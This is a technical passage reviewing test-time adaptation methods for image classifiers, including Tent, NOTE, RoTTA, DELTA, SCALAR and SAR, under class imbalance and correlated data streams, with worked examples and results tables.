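A large batch or a running average gives good statistics only if the images contain a representative mix of classes. In an *unbalanced* test set, the mix is skewed throughout. A camera on a highway records far more cars than cyclists on any day. In a *correlated stream*, neighboring images tend to share a class, even if all classes are equally common in the long run. A camera outside a school may record mostly buses at eight in the morning and mostly bicycles at noon. Video often has both problems. Individual batches are skewed in both cases, but averaging over a longer period removes the skew only from the correlated stream.

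### How the class mix biases the statistics

Suppose a channel has mean +1 for buses and −1 for bicycles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the network predicts "bus" when the normalized value is positive. On balanced source data, the overall mean is 0, so the boundary is two within-class standard deviations from each class's mean, and the network misclassifies 2.3 percent of each class.

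Suppose buses make up 90 percent of a test batch. The batch mean is $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$, so recomputation moves the boundary to an activation of 0.8. This is only 0.4 standard deviations below the center for buses, so 34.5 percent of them are misclassified, although the images have not changed.

| Share of buses in the batch | Boundary after recomputation | Buses misclassified | Total error |
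|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 11.5% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With 90 percent buses, the best boundary would be at about −0.27, because an ambiguous image is more likely to be a bus. Recomputation therefore moves the boundary in the wrong direction. But if fog had raised every activation in a balanced batch by 0.8, the batch mean would also be 0.8, and subtracting it would be correct. The mean alone is therefore not enough to distinguish fog from class imbalance.

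If batches in a correlated stream alternated between means of 0.8 and −0.8, their running average would be close to 0. The running variance would still be too low (0.61 instead of 1.25) because each batch contains little of the variation between classes, so later layers would receive values about 43 percent too large. In an unbalanced stream, every batch has a mean near 0.8, so the running average would also be near 0.8, which would put the boundary in the wrong place.

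Channels that respond about equally to all classes don't have this problem. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that later layers are more sensitive to label shift and that individual features can be specific to certain classes. It therefore proposes recomputing statistics only for selected channels.

Moderate imbalance among many classes also lowers accuracy only slightly. In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) resampled CIFAR-100-C so that the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest. Recomputation was 64.3 percent accurate, compared with 64.6 percent on balanced data. They conclude that imbalance has relatively little effect on the statistics. But with 100 classes, the most common one still made up only about 2.5 percent of the images, so the result is weak evidence about a highway camera that records mostly cars.

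### How entropy updates favor common classes

Class skew also affects Tent's gradient steps. If 58 of the 64 images in a batch show buses, the summed gradient mainly changes the scales and shifts to make the model more confident about buses. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) calls this local overfitting. The bias toward "bus" improves accuracy while buses dominate but causes errors once the mix changes. In a test with severe motion blur and a constantly changing class mix, the model eventually collapsed.

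The bias can develop even when the classes are balanced, as Nielen and colleagues' hospital data showed. Zhao, Chen and Xia counted how often a network predicted each class on CIFAR-100's test set, which has 100 images per class. On clean images, the network predicted its most frequent class 46 more times than its least frequent one. With severe Gaussian noise, this gap was 956. The next table shows how adaptation changed it. All the adapted versions use statistics averaged over time, and the last also gives less weight to classes that the model predicts often.

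| Method | Accuracy, shuffled | Gap, shuffled | Accuracy, correlated | Gap, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.0% | 956 | 27.0% | 956 |
| New statistics only | 58.0% | 122 | 56.7% | 130 |
| New statistics and Tent | 62.2% | 270 | 57.1% | 469 |
| New statistics, Tent and class weights | 63.9% | 122 | 60.4% | 165 |

Recomputing the normalization statistics removed most of the imbalance in the predictions. Minimizing entropy with Tent then raised accuracy but brought back some of the imbalance, especially on the correlated stream.

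### Diversity terms and equal class frequencies

One way to discourage this bias is to add a *diversity term* to the loss, which penalizes the model when its predictions, averaged over many images, differ from a chosen class distribution. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) gives the general form and notes that Tent is the special case without such a term. If the chosen distribution is uniform, the penalty amounts to maximizing the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$. Combined with entropy minimization at equal weight, this gives

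$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)-H(\bar p).$$

MEMO instead lowers the entropy of its average prediction, but it averages over views of one image, not over different images.

For balanced data, the term prevents a collapsed model from minimizing the loss. A model that confidently assigns every input to one class has $L=0$, which is higher than the minimum of $-\log C$ reached by a confident and correct model.

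With 90 buses and 10 bicycles, however, the correct model no longer has the lowest loss. If it is fully confident, its average prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and $L=-0.33$. A model that confidently mislabels 40 of the buses as bicycles has an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and $L=-0.69$. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor a model with a 40 percent error rate. Replacing the uniform target with the true class frequencies would fix this, but an operator without labels usually doesn't know them.

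Zhao, Chen and Xia measured the effect on ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy in percent for a uniform-output penalty at two strengths and for their own class weights, with the rest of the method unchanged.

| Method | Balanced, shuffled | Balanced, correlated | Unbalanced, shuffled | Unbalanced, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker penalty | 47.6 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 36.5 |
| Stronger penalty | 48.9 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
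| Class weights | 49.9 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 44.8 |

The stronger penalty worked better on shuffled, balanced data and much worse everywhere else. It failed on the correlated stream, even though the classes were balanced overall, because the model has to meet the target on each short stretch of images, where the classes are not balanced.

Another approach conditions the model on the class frequencies. Before deployment, *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) trains a small additional network that maps a class distribution to parameters for part of the classifier. This removes the assumption of equal frequencies, but it requires source data to train the network and an estimate of the frequencies at test time.

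### Constructing correlated streams

Most benchmarks have no natural order, so researchers rearrange their images. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, divide the stream into consecutive segments. For each class, they draw proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and split that class's images among the segments in those proportions. A lower concentration parameter puts more of each class into a few segments.

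Zhao, Chen and Xia do the same with ten segments. If the concentration is $\rho$ and there are $J$ segments, the probability that two images of the same class land in the same segment is

$$\frac{\rho+1}{J\rho+1}.$$

With ten segments, this is 0.18 for $\rho=1$, 0.25 for $\rho=0.5$ and 0.55 for $\rho=0.1$, compared with 0.10 when every segment gets an equal share of each class. To make a stream unbalanced as well, they first resample the images so that class frequencies fall exponentially, then arrange the remaining images into segments.

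Gong and colleagues consider ImageNet's 50 test images per class too few for this procedure, so they sort the images by class instead. A batch of 64 then contains only two or three of the 1,000 classes, a much harsher test than most real streams would be.

Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, also change the corruption over time. They run the model through all 15 corruption types at the highest severity without resetting it, and the classes are correlated within each type.

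Test streams with the same concentration value can differ in difficulty, so error rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-100-C with a value of 0.1, recomputation had an error of 64.8 percent in Zhao, Chen and Xia's test and 52.9 percent in Yuan and colleagues'. Both used a ResNeXt-29 with an unadapted error of about 46 percent. Zhao, Chen and Xia used larger batches (200 images instead of 64), which usually reduce error, so their stream was probably more strongly correlated.

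### NOTE

Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, classifies one image at a time and learns from a balanced memory of earlier images. Its first component, *instance-aware batch normalization*, starts from the stored statistics and corrects them only when the current image differs clearly from them. If $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ are a channel's stored mean and standard deviation, $\tilde\mu$ is the image's own mean and $L$ is the number of positions in the feature map, the layer uses the mean

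$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \frac{4\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right).$$

The function $\psi(x;\lambda)$ moves $x$ toward zero by $\lambda$ and returns zero if $|x|$ is less than $\lambda$. The layer corrects the variance in the same way. If the stored mean is 0, the stored standard deviation is 1, and the feature map has 56 by 56 positions, the threshold $\lambda$ for the mean is about 0.07. A foggy image with a mean of 2 then gets a corrected mean of 1.93, while an image with a mean of 0.05 gets no correction.

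The threshold comes from the sampling error of $L$ independent values. Neighboring pixels aren't independent, so ordinary clear images will often exceed it in early layers. In a late layer with 7 by 7 positions, the threshold is 0.57 and the stored statistics change much less. This difference is probably useful, since later layers are the most sensitive to class mix and Lim and colleagues found that early layers need more correction.

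The second component, *prediction-balanced reservoir sampling*, decides which 64 images to keep in memory:

1. While the memory has space, add every new image with its predicted label.
2. Once it is full, find the predicted class or classes with the most images in it.
3. If the new image's predicted class is not among them, replace a random image from one of those classes.
4. If it is, replace a random image of the same predicted class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in memory and $n$ is the number seen so far.

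The last rule keeps a random sample of each common class over time, instead of only its latest images. After every 64 test images, NOTE moves the stored normalization statistics 1 percent of the way toward the statistics of the images in memory, and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to reduce prediction entropy.

The table shows Gong and colleagues' error rates at the highest severity, in percent.

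| Method | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Recomputed statistics | 73.4 | 21.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| Tent | 76.4 | 18.8 | 66.9 | 40.3 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| NOTE | 21.1 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |

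On the CIFAR sets, the order of the images hardly affects NOTE's accuracy, but Tent is more accurate on shuffled data. Much of NOTE's advantage on correlated data comes from its normalization layer, which alone lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3 to 24.6 percent. Balancing the memory by predicted class contributed little. Averaged over the two CIFAR sets, the error on correlated data was 34.0 percent with balancing and 34.3 percent with random sampling over time. These streams are balanced in the long run, so a random sample is already nearly balanced. Balancing would probably matter more on an unbalanced stream.

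NOTE can't adapt an ordinary downloaded network. Gong and colleagues trained the CIFAR networks with the new layer, and they inserted it into the ImageNet network and then fine-tuned that network for 30 epochs, which requires labeled source data.

### RoTTA

RoTTA, by Yuan and colleagues, uses the ordinary pretrained network but replaces each layer's statistics with running averages. These averages start at the source values and move 5 percent of the way toward the memory's statistics at each update. Because the memory contains a mix of classes, its variance includes the differences between classes, unlike the variance of a single correlated batch.

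RoTTA's memory also holds 64 images and divides the space equally among predicted classes. When it has to choose which image to remove, it takes the one with the highest score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}}+\frac{H(p)}{\log C},$$

where $A$ is the number of test images that have arrived since the image entered memory. The first term rises from 0.5 to 1 with age, while the second ranges from 0 to 1, so uncertainty can outweigh age. A very old image with a fully confident prediction scores about 1. It stays if its only rival is a new image with more than half the maximum entropy. With 100 classes, the memory can hold only one image per predicted class and has to leave at least 36 classes out.

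RoTTA trains a student copy of the network to match a teacher copy's predictions on differently altered views of each stored image, instead of minimizing entropy. Older images count less in the loss. Training changes only the scales and shifts, and the teacher moves 0.1 percent of the way toward the student after each step. The table shows percentage errors on Yuan and colleagues' changing, correlated stream.

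| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA without the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with entropy minimization | 78.2 | 95.0 |

RoTTA needs all three components. The last row shows that a balanced memory and slowly changing statistics don't prevent collapse when the model minimizes entropy on the stored images. NOTE also collapsed on CIFAR-100-C, where its error rose from 45.7 percent on the first corruption to 98.2 percent on the last. Yuan and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for their experiments, ten times what Gong and colleagues used for NOTE. If Yuan and colleagues also ran NOTE at that rate, the higher rate may have contributed to the collapse.

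Both methods also have to keep a buffer of test images, which may be a problem for a camera that records people. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes such buffers as forbidden or severely restricted in continual adaptation.

### DELTA

DELTA, a method by Zhao, Chen and Xia, stores no images. It has one component for each of the two mechanisms, and both components can be added to Tent.

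For the statistics, it uses running averages $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ over the test batches. Substituting these directly into the normalization layers worked well without gradient steps, but Tent's accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-100-C fell from 68.5 to 21.8 percent. When Tent changes one layer's shift parameter, the next layer's inputs change, and normalizing with that layer's updated statistics later removes part of the change. A gradient that treats the statistics as constants doesn't account for this, so the parameters can keep growing.

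DELTA avoids this with *batch renormalization*. If $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the batch's own statistics, the layer computes

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_r},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_b-\mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

and treats $r$ and $d$ as constants in the backward pass. Substituting them gives $\hat x=(x-\mu_r)/\sigma_r$, so the output is the same as with running averages. But the gradient still passes through $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$, as in standard Tent. With this change, accuracy was 68.8 percent on shuffled data and 64.1 percent on a correlated stream where standard Tent reached only 23.7 percent.

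For the gradient steps, DELTA keeps a running average $z$ of the predicted class probabilities and weights each image by $1/z_k$, where $k$ is its predicted class, then rescales the weights to average 1 within the batch. Suppose the running average is 0.30 for buses and 0.05 for bicycles, and a batch contains 58 predicted buses and 6 predicted bicycles. Each predicted bus gets a weight of about 0.68 and each predicted bicycle about 4.1, which raises the bicycles' share of the total weight from 9 to 38 percent. Nielen and colleagues later used weights that counter prediction bias in much the same way.

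The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent. The unbalanced streams have a 10-to-1 ratio between the most and least common classes.

| Stream | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent | Tent with DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, shuffled | 18.0 | 31.5 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Balanced, correlated ($\rho=0.5$) | 18.0 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 43.1 |
| Balanced, correlated ($\rho=0.1$) | 18.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 40.3 |
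| Unbalanced, shuffled | 17.9 | 31.5 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| Unbalanced, correlated ($\rho=0.5$) | 17.9 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 42.1 |

Most of the improvement on correlated data comes from changing the normalization statistics through batch renormalization. On a correlated stream with a 20-to-1 class imbalance, Tent was 22.5 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 24.8 percent with class weights alone, 39.6 percent with batch renormalization alone, and 41.9 percent with both.

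The results for unbalanced streams may overstate the benefit of the class weights. Zhao, Chen and Xia report accuracy averaged over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A method that gives up some accuracy on common classes to improve on rare ones can score better by this measure while making more errors overall.

### Matching predictions to a class distribution

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces SCALAR, a more recent method that corrects the predictions the model uses as training targets. SCALAR keeps a teacher network's outputs for recent images (1,024 for ImageNet-C) in a table with one row per image and one column per class. It alternately rescales the columns so that each class's total matches a chosen distribution, and the rows so that each image's probabilities sum to 1. A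 student network then learns partly from the rescaled predictions. For example, suppose an image has probabilities of 0.55 for "bus" and 0.45 for "bicycle". If rescaling the columns halves the first and doubles the second, the target becomes "bicycle" with a probability of 0.77 after the row is rescaled.

They tested this on an ImageNet-C stream where 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so the common classes made up 84 percent of the images. The set of common classes changed with each corruption. The table shows a vision transformer's percent error, averaged over three runs, at three adaptation speeds set by the learning rate and the teacher's averaging rate.

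| Method | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SCALAR | 86.8 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Uniform target | 48.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| True class frequencies | 46.1 | 42.5 | 48.2 |

With fast adaptation, two of the three runs without SCALAR collapsed. A uniform target prevented this, even though it was far from the true class mix. When adaptation was slow and already stable, the same target slightly raised the error. Even the true frequencies did not help at that speed, so a wrong target is not the only drawback of rescaling. A uniform target may therefore be worth using when collapse is a real risk, even though it wrongly assumes that all classes are equally common.

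### Tests on naturally ordered data

Tests on real sequences confirm that correlation can make standard adaptation worse than no adaptation. Zhao, Chen and Xia classified 49,006 segments from 1,686 YouTube videos, with objects in 21 categories, using a ResNet-18 trained on still photographs. Accuracy was 74.0 percent without adaptation, 51.4 percent with recomputed statistics, 51.7 percent with Tent, and 75.7 percent with Tent and DELTA.

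DELTA thus avoided a loss of more than 20 points but gained only 1.7 points over the unadapted network. On this dataset, each update gave the new batch a weight of only 0.1 percent in the running statistics, and the stream had about 245 batches. If the averages started from the source statistics, as seems likely, the source statistics still had a weight of about 78 percent at the end. Much of DELTA's success here may therefore come from changing the statistics very little.

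Gong and colleagues tested NOTE on driving footage with artificial rain and on two sets of sensor recordings of human activity. The table shows error in percent.

| Method | Driving (KITTI) | Body-worn sensors (HARTH) | Smartphones (ExtraSensory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| NOTE | 10.9 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

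The driving test is the one most like the roadside camera, and NOTE's gain of 1.4 points on it is smaller than the variation between runs. Its gains on the sensor data are much larger. In HARTH, the sensors were worn on the back in training and on the thigh in testing, so there was a large shift to correct.

The order of the images can also provide information. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate how often each class follows each other class and use this to correct the current prediction. If $q_t$ is the model's prediction, $p_{t-1}$ the previous corrected prediction and $A$ the matrix of estimated transition probabilities, then with equal class priors

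$$p_t(k)\propto q_t(k)\,\big(A^\top p_{t-1}\big)(k).$$

Suppose the network gives running a probability of 0.55 and walking 0.45, based on motion sensor data. If the person was just sitting, and the matrix makes walking nine times as likely as running after sitting, the corrected probability of walking is about 0.88. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged, and an optional gate reduces the correction when the order of the data doesn't help prediction.

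Kim and colleagues tested the temporal correction on wildlife cameras, wearable sensors, sleep recordings and text sequences, and report improvements of up to 6.35 percent. On average, it gained 1.49 points over the unadapted models, compared with 0.45 for Tent alone and 1.01 for the two combined, so adding Tent reduced the average gain. LAME, which also changes only the outputs, likewise benefits when neighboring images share a class.

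### Balancing with unreliable labels

NOTE, RoTTA, DELTA and SCALAR all balance *predicted* classes, which are least reliable under strong shifts. In Zhao, Chen and Xia's test with Gaussian noise, the unadapted network predicted one class at least 956 times, although only 100 images belonged to it, so at least 89 percent of those predictions were wrong. A memory that reserved space for this class would fill that space mostly with images of other classes.

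Balancing methods reduce the influence of classes that the model predicts often. This helps if the model predicts "bus" for 60 percent of images because of fog, but it pushes the model toward errors if 60 percent of the vehicles really are buses. Yuan and colleagues add that aggressive updates can make the memory's class balance unreliable, so a method may stop protecting the model just as it starts to collapse.

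Correcting the statistics before balancing reduces the first problem. In the same noise test, new statistics alone cut the gap between the most and least predicted classes from 956 to 122. A few labels would help with the second problem. An operator who labels 100 frames to choose Tent's settings could also use them to estimate class frequencies, as long as the frames come from random times throughout a whole day. If buses make up 30 percent of the traffic, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, accurate enough to show whether a uniform target is badly wrong.

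## Sharpness-aware updates and other guards against collapse

A balanced memory or better statistics can remove one source of bad updates, but RoTTA's ablation showed that entropy minimization can collapse even with both. Another approach is to make the update itself safer. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), introduces SAR, short for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization. They first tested Tent in three difficult conditions: mixed corruptions, single images, and class frequencies that change along the stream.

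### Three networks in three difficult streams

Niu and colleagues suspected batch normalization because all three conditions distort its batch statistics, so they compared two ResNet-50s, one with batch normalization and one with group normalization, and a vision transformer with layer normalization. To change the class frequencies, they gave one class at a time a higher probability of appearing. In the most extreme version, the images arrived sorted by class.

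The table shows Tent's percent accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity levels 5 and 3. BN and GN are the two ResNets, and ViT is the transformer.

| Test stream | BN, level 5 | GN, level 5 | ViT, level 5 | BN, level 3 | GN, level 3 | ViT, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 39.7 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 2.3 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 41.1 | 33.1 | 70.2 |
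| One image at a time | 0.1 | 21.5 | 47.7 | 0.2 | 55.2 | 69.2 |
| Sorted by class | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 | 3.4 | 55.4 | 69.5 |

Tent reduced the batch-normalization network's accuracy in five of the six tests, the group-normalization network's in four and the transformer's in one. Niu and colleagues conclude that group and layer normalization make adaptation more stable. This is clearly true for single images and sorted classes, but with mixed corruptions at level 3, Tent slightly raised the batch-normalization network's accuracy and lowered the group-normalization network's by 21 points.

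The group-normalization network can also fail under easy conditions. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Tent on this network with batches of 64 from shuffled streams, each containing one corruption at level 5. The network's accuracy fell from 30.6 to 25.1 percent, while in the earlier study the batch-normalization network rose from 18.0 to 42.6 percent in the same kind of stream. Biased batch statistics can't explain the drop, because the group-normalization network doesn't use batch statistics.

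The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization layer, because the transformer has a different architecture and its weights come from pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Layer normalization alone doesn't prevent collapse. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalization, behaved more like the group-normalization ResNet. Tent lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.7 to 29.4 percent on severely corrupted images sorted by class.

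Larger batches did not solve the problem of mixed corruptions for batch normalization. Tent's accuracy at level 5 rose from 2.3 percent with batches of 64 to 16.4 percent with batches of 1,024, still below the unadapted model's 18.0 percent. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to better statistics. But the larger batches also meant one sixteenth as many updates at the same learning rate, so part of the rise may come from adapting less.

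### Gradients before and during collapse

Niu and colleagues studied how collapse develops by recording the group-normalization network's predictions and gradients on shuffled images with Gaussian noise. At noise level 3, the length of the gradient stayed stable. At level 5, it jumped and then fell to almost zero, while the network came to predict the same class for nearly every image. The collapse began after about 120 of the stream's 782 batches.

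The fall to zero follows from the entropy formula, whose gradient vanishes when one class has all the probability. A collapsed model doesn't recover by itself because further images produce almost no gradient, so they can't move the parameters back.

The jump is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues infer that some noisy images produce large gradients that cause the collapse. But a batch's gradient can also grow because the gradients of its images begin to point in similar directions. If 64 images each have a gradient of length 1 in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 1/8. If all the gradients push the model toward the same class, the length of the average can approach 1, although no single image has a larger gradient than before. In that case, the jump would be a sign that collapse is already under way. The later study found that gradients rise continually beforehand,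 which suggests a gradual process more than the effect of a few harmful images.

### How SAR computes an update

SAR tries to remove images with large gradients by discarding those whose entropy is above EATA's threshold. It doesn't use EATA's weights or redundancy test. SAR filters by entropy because the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes, while the typical size of a gradient varies between networks and corruptions, so no single gradient threshold would work for all of them. The entropy filter removes some of the images with large gradients but keeps others that have low entropy.

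For the remaining images, SAR tries to find parameters around which entropy stays low, so that a bad update does less damage. It replaces the entropy $E(\Theta)$ with the highest entropy within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\Theta$:

$$E^{SA}(\Theta)=\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}E(\Theta+\epsilon).$$

This is *sharpness-aware minimization*, which Foret and colleagues introduced for supervised training in 2021. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot, and flat if it doesn't.

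Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so the method approximates it. If $g$ is the gradient of the entropy, then $E(\Theta+\epsilon)\approx E(\Theta)+\epsilon^\top g$. The perturbation of length $\rho$ that raises this most points along the gradient:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Suppose there are two parameters, with gradient $(3,4)$ and $\rho=0.05$. The gradient's length is 5, so the perturbation is $0.05\times(3,4)/5=(0.03,0.04)$, which raises entropy by about $0.03\times3+0.04\times4=0.25$.

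SAR then computes the gradient again at the perturbed parameters and applies it to the *original* ones. If the entropy has a second derivative of 10 along the first parameter and 100 along the second, with no interaction between them, the new gradient is

$$(3+10\times0.03,\;4+100\times0.04)=(3.3,\,8.0).$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, the parameters change by $(-0.0033,-0.0080)$, compared with $(-0.0030,-0.0040)$ for an ordinary step. The method moves faster along the sharply curved direction. To first order, the new gradient is

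$$g+\rho\,\frac{(\nabla^2E)\,g}{\lVert g\rVert}=\nabla\big(E+\rho\lVert g\rVert\big),$$

so SAR minimizes entropy plus a penalty on the length of its gradient.

SAR also keeps a running average of the prediction entropy on the selected images, giving each new value a weight of 0.1. If the average falls below 0.2, SAR restores the original scales and shifts. An entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a 95-to-5 split between two classes, so an average this low is suspicious on severely corrupted images with 1,000 possible classes. On an easy ten-class task, a good model could reach it without collapsing, so the threshold would have to be lower.

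Like Tent, SAR updates only scales and shifts, but it freezes those in the last of ResNet's four stages and in the last three blocks of the transformer. Niu and colleagues freeze them because deep layers are more sensitive and matter more to the original model.

The second gradient adds little to the running time. In a test with 50,000 noisy images, only 12,710 passed the filter, so SAR needed about 25,000 backward passes, two for each of these images. It took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent and more than 15 hours for MEMO.

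### Separating the filter, the sharpness step and the reset

Niu and colleagues added SAR's components one at a time at severity level 5. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Tent's scores for comparison.

| Network and stream | Tent | Plain entropy | With filter | With sharpness step | With reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GN, mixed | 13.4 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| GN, single images | 21.5 | 24.7 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
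| GN, sorted | 22.0 | 24.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| ViT, mixed | 16.5 | 18.5 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| ViT, single images | 47.7 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| ViT, sorted | 47.3 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

The filter gives the largest gain in most rows. For the transformer on mixed corruptions, it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The difference between the first two columns is surprising, because Tent also minimizes plain entropy. The ablation presumably starts from SAR's choice of trainable parameters, which excludes the last layers. If so, freezing those layers raised the group-normalization network's accuracy on mixed corruptions by 20 points, far more than the filter and the sharpness step combined. Niu and colleagues do not list this choice among SAR's main components, but an operator could also freeze those layers in plain Tent without adding computation.

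The sharpness step adds more than 2 points in only two of the six rows. For the group-normalization network on sorted classes, over half of the 5.3-point gain comes from fog, where accuracy rose from 2.4 to 49.3 percent. The step made little difference on most other corruptions, so its main benefit in that stream was preventing collapse on a few of them.

The reset matters even more rarely. In the transformer's sorted streams, it raised accuracy on snow from 19.7 to 49.1 percent and on frost from 22.1 to 48.3 percent. These two corruptions account for its entire average gain. In the 2025 study, SAR's reset triggered only three times across all experiments.

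Even the complete method can reduce accuracy. With sorted classes, it lowered the group-normalization network's accuracy from 18.7 to 7.1 percent on elastic distortion and from 40.4 to 23.9 percent on snow. In fog, the same network improved from 33.6 to 50.1 percent on the sorted stream but fell to 25.7 percent when images arrived one at a time. The method could therefore greatly improve the roadside camera's accuracy in fog or reduce it, depending on how the images arrive.

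SAR's advantage is also smaller on natural images than on artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions, sorted by class, SAR raised the group-normalization network's accuracy from 40.8 to 42.9 percent and the transformer's from 43.1 to 52.0 percent. Tent reached 41.7 and 45.2 percent, respectively.

### Whether flatness explains the gain

Some good evidence suggests that the sharpness step does what Niu and colleagues intended. When the transformer adapted on single images, the step improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, often by several points. Robustness to bad updates should help most in this setting, because single images give the noisiest gradients. The result also doesn't depend on a finely tuned $\rho$. On shot noise, accuracy stayed between 47.2 and 47.7 percent for values from 0.03 to 0.1, though it fell to 40.3 percent at 0.01.

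Niu and colleagues also tested whether limiting the size of each update would work as well as SAR, and found that it did not. For the transformer on the sorted shot-noise stream, capping the gradient's length at 1.0 did not prevent collapse. A cap of 0.1 kept the model stable but barely improved on its unadapted accuracy of 6.7 percent, while SAR reached about 47 percent.

But flatness can't be the whole explanation, because the entropy loss is also flat around a collapsed model. If a model predicts "bus" for every image by a wide margin, a small change in its parameters leaves its entropy near zero, so the sharpness-aware loss is also near its minimum. Minimizing this loss can make collapse harder to reach from the starting parameters, but it doesn't penalize a collapsed solution. The transformer's failures on snow and frost before the reset are consistent with this.

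Plots of the entropy around the adapted parameters give only weak support. For the transformer, the region of lowest entropy is wider after SAR than after Tent. For the group-normalization network, Niu and colleagues plotted Tent at batch 120, just before it collapsed, but SAR at the end of its run, so that comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the timing.

The 2025 study provides stronger evidence that factors other than sharpness matter. Before running Tent on sorted images with Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues took six steps on random batches to make the group-normalization network's features less biased and less correlated. This preparation raised Tent's accuracy from 2.6 to 33.5 percent, about the same as SAR's 33.7 percent without it. The Tent run that followed had no sharpness step, so a better starting point was enough to prevent collapse here. This agrees with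 Nielen and colleagues' finding that initial prediction bias drives many collapses.

The sharpness step probably helps by restraining growth in the gradient, but it is still unclear whether the final flatness matters. Perturbing the parameters by the same distance in a random direction would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, searching for the direction that increases entropy most would be unnecessary.

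### Feature penalties in SAR2

SAR's extension, SAR2, acts on the features that the final layer classifies. Niu and colleagues tracked two quantities during adaptation. *Redundancy* measures how strongly different feature dimensions vary together. If there are $D$ dimensions and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimensions $i$ and $j$, it is

$$R=\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i\ne j}r_{ij}^2.$$

With two dimensions and a correlation of 0.8, $R=0.64+0.64=1.28$. *Inequity* measures how much the classifier favors some classes when it receives the average feature vector $\mu$:

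$$I=\log C-H(p'),\qquad p'=\mathrm{softmax}(h(\mu)),$$

where $h$ is the final classifier. If the average feature vector gives all classes equal probability, $I=0$. If it gives "bus" 0.9 and "bicycle" 0.1, then $I=0.693-0.325=0.368$.

Before any adaptation, inequity and redundancy were both higher at severity level 5 than at level 3. During the collapse at level 5, inequity grew at an increasing rate from early on, while redundancy stayed stable at first and then rose sharply. Both remained stable at level 3. An operator might therefore be able to use inequity as an early warning, although these recordings come from a single network and one type of noise.

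SAR2 adds penalties on both quantities to SAR's loss. Computing them directly from each batch would cause two problems. In a correlated stream, every image in a batch might show a bus. The average feature vector should then resemble the features of a bus, and penalizing that would damage correct features. If a batch held only one image, there would be no correlations to compute.

SAR2 avoids these problems by storing one average feature vector for each predicted class. At each update, it does the following:

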